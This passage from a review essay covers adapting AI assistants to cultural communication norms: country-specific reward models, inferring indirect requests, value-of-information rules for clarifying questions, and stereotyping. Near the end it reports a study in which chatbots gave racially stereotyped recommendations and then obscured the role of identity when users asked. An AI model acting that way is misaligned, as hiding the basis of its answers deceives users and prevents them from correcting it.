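CARE also differs from the problem of the draft, because its questions are clear and the raters judged whether the answers suited their culture. On social norms, the category closest to conventions of speech, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.83 points. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings. Other raters scored a sample of the same answers and largely agreed, but so few people can't represent how people across a whole country hint. To teach a model to understand hints, a developer would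 need requests from local people whose goals are known.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, start from a general reward model and adapt it to one country at a time. They used choices that people in seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, had made for PRISM. Their method first discards the choices that the general model already predicts. It then gives each remaining choice a weight:

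$$W = \min\!\big(e^{(r(y_+) - r(y_-))/\beta},\, 1\big)$$

Here $r(y_+)$ and $r(y_-)$ are the general model's scores for the response the person chose and the one they rejected, and $\beta$ sets how fast the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a choice gets 37% of its full weight if the general model scores the rejected response one point higher, and 5% if the gap is three points. The researchers reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a real cultural difference, while a strong one is more likely to reflect an error or an extreme view.

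They tried the method on two reward models and measured how often each predicted people's choices, averaged over the seven countries:

| | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, unadapted | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all the country's choices | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Discarding only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Discarding and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

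Compared with ordinary training on the same country's data, the best version gained 1.3 percentage points with one model and about 0.1 with the other. Discarding alone did worse than chance, probably because a model trained only on disagreements learns to contradict the general model everywhere. The gains for single countries are larger, up to 7 points, but less certain, because a country could qualify with just over 20 participants, which would leave about three people in its test set.

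The researchers also examined just the choices that the general OpenAssistant model got wrong. The model with ordinary training predicted 27.4% of these correctly, and the model trained with the full method predicted 28.7%. Oh and colleagues don't aim for a high score on these choices, because they don't want a model that exaggerates what is distinctive about a country. But the adapted model still mispredicts most of the choices that set a country apart.

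The weighting could do harm when communicative norms differ. Suppose a user writes "Perhaps it could be a little shorter", and the general model scores the 900-word edit three points above the 500-word edit because its annotators took the phrase literally. An indirect speaker who chooses the 500-word edit disagrees strongly with the model, so that choice gets a weight of only 5%. The method would then discount the evidence that could correct the misreading. Distributional preference learning would at least flag such a prompt as contested. Oh and colleagues also warn that their data are all in English and that treating a country as uniform can hide its minorities.

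### Estimating the norm from a person's messages

An assistant could also infer the user's communicative norm during the conversation instead of assuming one at the start. *Communicate to Play* tests this in Codenames Duet, a cooperative game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which of 25 words it refers to. A British player might use "boot" as a clue for part of a car, but an American partner would think of footwear.

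The clue-giver in the paper is a program with several models of its partner, each trained on a different group's past guesses. After every guess, it checks how probable that guess was under each model and updates a running score:

$$w_i \leftarrow \beta\, w_i + (1-\beta)\, P_i(\text{guess} \mid \text{clue})$$

The program then chooses its next clue for the group with the highest score. Over 100 boards, it won more often than either a program that took words literally or one that reasoned about a single fixed partner.

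All the players in that test were simulated, and the groups were levels of education, because these differed most in the data. A model trained on graduates correctly predicted other graduates' guesses 59.9% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a model trained on everyone else. The gap between Americans and foreigners was smaller, about 4 to 5 points. The program also assigns its partner to one group at a time and cannot detect a partner who fits none of them.

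The clue-giver knows which word it meant and can see whether the partner understood. An AI assistant usually sees only the user's words, so it could need about a hundred messages to work out a user's norm. But if a user hedges, gets 900 words and replies that they needed 500, the assistant knows both how the user phrased the request and what they wanted. In the invented figures used earlier, 70% of indirect speakers hedge when they want a major cut, compared with 10% of direct speakers. If the assistant had thought the two norms equally likely, this one correction raises the probability that the user is an indirect speaker to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 88%.

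The alternative is a literal default, in which the assistant takes people at their word and leaves it to them to object. This is simple and predictable, and the experiments on demonstrations gave some reason to think that literal interpretation works better when people don't behave as expected. But with the same figures, the assistant is wrong about four times as often when an indirect speaker hedges as when a direct speaker does, so its errors mainly affect indirect speakers.

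A literal reading can also be risky. An assistant that took the Hindi "let's see, I'll try" at face value might buy a ticket for someone who had declined. A safer default is to take whichever action is easiest to undo, which means keeping the original text of a draft and holding off on a payment or deletion, even if the refusal might be a ritual one.

### Naming the culture in the prompt

Developers often take the quicker approach of telling the model about the user's culture or hoping it will notice. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether noticing is enough. They built 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries, most of which ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. Hints like a French shop or phone number revealed where the user lived. A French user should get the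 temperature in Celsius, and an American user in Fahrenheit.

After one hint, the best models named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right, but their choice of units improved much more slowly and remained less accurate. When the researchers instructed the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best ones closed this gap, but smaller models did not. Models in the taarof experiments similarly knew more about the custom than they applied when prompted in English.

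The researchers chose units because each country has a standard, which makes them relatively safe to adapt. Politeness has no such standard, so a model that applied the instruction that fixed the units to a hedged request would have to guess the user's country and then assume that the user hedges like the average person there.

Prompts that describe a culture have produced modest gains in translation. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five work emails by Americans into Japanese with three prompts. The first was only a request for a translation. The second added that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and the third also included rules of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated how suitable each translation was in politeness, directness and formality, and the average ratings for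 the three prompts were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83 out of 7, respectively. Both longer prompts did reliably better than the first, but the third was not reliably better than the second.

The second prompt mentioned the reader's rank as well as nationality, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The studies of Korean emails suggest that rank may matter a good deal. The emails also didn't become consistently less direct, even though the third prompt told the model that Japanese communication is often indirect. The changes were mostly to forms of address, apologies and expressions of humility.

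One of these changes shows how adaptation can distort a message. In the original request for a deadline extension, the writer blamed a dashboard that hadn't been updated. The translation made with the third prompt added the phrase "my failure to check properly", so an American sender who couldn't read Japanese would have accepted blame without knowing it. The raters could judge only whether the email sounded right, because they never saw the English.

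The effects of prompts also vary between models. When Guo and colleagues asked models to play a role, the average score rose in seven of twelve cases, but Gemma's score in Arabic fell from 5.3 to 4.1.

### Asking when the answer matters

An assistant that doesn't know the norm can ask about the goal instead. *Value of Information* (2026) sets out a rule from decision theory for when a question is worth asking:

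$$\text{NetVoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b_y)\Big] - \max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b) - c$$

Here $b$ is what the assistant currently believes, $b_y$ is what it would believe after hearing answer $y$ to question $q$, $\mathrm{EU}$ is the expected benefit of action $a$, and $c$ is the cost of the question. The assistant asks the question only if the result is positive.

If a wrong edit wastes ten minutes and a question takes two, as assumed earlier, asking after a hedged message loses an average of 0.9 minutes with a known direct speaker and saves 2.4 with a known indirect one. If the assistant doesn't know which norm applies and the two are equally common, the chance of a major cut is 32% and asking saves an average of 1.2 minutes, so it should ask. Indirect speakers then save time on average, but direct speakers still lose 0.9 minutes per hedged message.

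The rule helps only if the assistant treats the norm as uncertain, since one that assumes everyone is a direct speaker will never ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a method of this kind. In a household planning task, the method satisfied people's preferences 13–15% better than a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking a fifth as many questions. It also took into account that asking was not always worthwhile when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and asked for fewer clarifications the longer they reasoned.

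Quicker corrections also favor guessing in the draft example. If restoring or deepening a cut takes one minute instead of ten, acting on a guess takes up an average of 0.44 minutes of even an indirect speaker's time, less than the two minutes for a question. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a similar OpenAI rule, under which the company's models should attempt most requests and state their assumptions, but ask first when a mistake would have serious consequences or the request is completely unclear. An assistant following this rule might write, "I cut this to 900 words and can go down to 500."

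However, besides spending a minute correcting an edit, a person who hedges to avoid imposing may dislike telling the assistant that it got something wrong. If so, the assistant's offer to go down to 500 helps more than an open invitation to complain, because the user only has to say yes.

*PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) tests selective questions in Chinese and Japanese, using a system that helps people reply to messages from professors, colleagues and others. The system labels each relevant fact, such as who else will read the reply or whether a deadline can move, as observed, inferred or unknown. It asks at most one question, and only if the answer could change the reply. To train it, the researchers wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in whether they revealed one decisive fact.

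Native speakers then ranked three replies to each of ten scenarios in their own language. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| | Chinese judges (9) | Japanese judges (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to the model | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| General advice on relationship, channel and tone | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 1.97 |

Eight of the nine Chinese judges gave PragAlign the best average rank, and the overall difference was statistically significant. There was no reliable difference in Japanese, and none of the three judges ranked PragAlign best on average. Three people are far too few to conclude that the method doesn't suit Japanese users. The two groups favoured the same kind of reply in five of the ten scenarios. Their differences were over brevity, boundaries and how much to explain.

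Whenever PragAlign asked a question, it received the answer, which the other two methods never had. Part of its advantage may come from this extra information, and the experiment had no version that always asked for comparison. The judges saw only the finished replies, so the study did not measure how annoying the questions were. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a design that would measure this. It removes some requirements from the request the assistant sees, then checks whether the final output meets them. It trains the assistant with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, then has real users write their own requests and stop whenever they like.

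Direct questions may not suit everyone either. "Do you want 500 words or 900?" may be a relief to someone who hedged out of habit, but someone who hedged to avoid making a blunt demand would now have to make one. In taarof, a guest who is asked whether they really don't want food may only give another ritual refusal. Showing the user two finished edits and letting them choose one might avoid the problem, but it would give them more to read. None of these studies compared the two approaches across cultures, though the comparison would be fairly easy to run.

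### Stereotypes and individual adaptation

The main objection to many of these remedies is that they rely on guessing how a person communicates from nationality, language or some other group label. This treats people as examples of a type, and the guess is wrong for anyone who differs from the average. In the student surveys, it would have been wrong about a third of the time even at work.

Chatbots already make guesses like this without telling anyone. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations to users from four American racial groups, whether users stated their identity or revealed it unintentionally. When users asked, the chatbots' answers obscured the role identity had played. An assistant that cut Koreans' drafts more heavily without saying so would also be hard to correct,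 because a Korean who wanted a light edit would see that it cut too much but wouldn't know why.

Group labels may not improve predictions much. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reviews earlier work in which individual annotators often differed more than demographic groups did, and giving a model demographic cues rarely brought it closer to people's judgements. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which sorting annotators by a single attribute, such as age, worked no better than sorting them at random. But the paper's own results show a substantial benefit from combining several attributes. Labels therefore carry information, though a developer may have to collect many of them to use it.

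The usual reply to the objection is to adapt to individuals and use group labels, if at all, as a weak starting guess. Suppose an assistant starts with a two-thirds probability that a user is an indirect speaker, based on where they live. The user plainly asks for a shorter draft, and the assistant later learns that they wanted a major cut. If 90% of direct speakers who want a major cut would ask plainly, and 30% of indirect speakers would, the probability that the user is indirect falls to 40%. A second such request lowers it to 18%. A wrong guess does limited harm when it can be corrected this quickly. It does more harm if the developer has built it into a country's reward model, because one user's messages can't change it there.

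Reward models can also adapt to individuals, and Oh and colleagues describe two methods for this, PAL and VPL. PAL learns a few typical patterns of preference and represents each user as a mixture of them, so a new user needs to supply only a few examples. VPL summarises each user's choices in a short hidden code. Researchers have tested both mainly on artificial data or on preferences between images. Oh and colleagues also note that a method can work well for users on average and still serve one group badly. Because these methods learn from choices, they could record an indirect speaker's convention as a preference for heavy editing.

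An assistant needs data to adapt to an individual, and the most useful data comes from its mistakes. New users haven't supplied any, so those whose conventions the developer didn't anticipate will still get a few bad edits at first. Occasional users may never get past that stage. The assistant also has to store evidence about how a person talks, or else start again in every conversation.

A record of how someone hedges, apologises or refuses can be sensitive because it may hint at where they grew up, how much schooling they had or how they feel about authority. The assistant could store less, such as a single note that this user's "a little" tends to mean a lot, and let the user read, change or delete it. Tenzer and colleagues propose letting users choose from a menu of cultural profiles, such as "Japanese workplace". This would also store little, but it would again apply a national average.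 A setting for how literally to take requests would give users the same control without tying it to a country.

Leaving a user's country out of their profile offers limited protection if the assistant also keeps the conversations. The models that Miao and colleagues tested usually needed just one passing detail, such as the name of a shop, to work out where a user lived.
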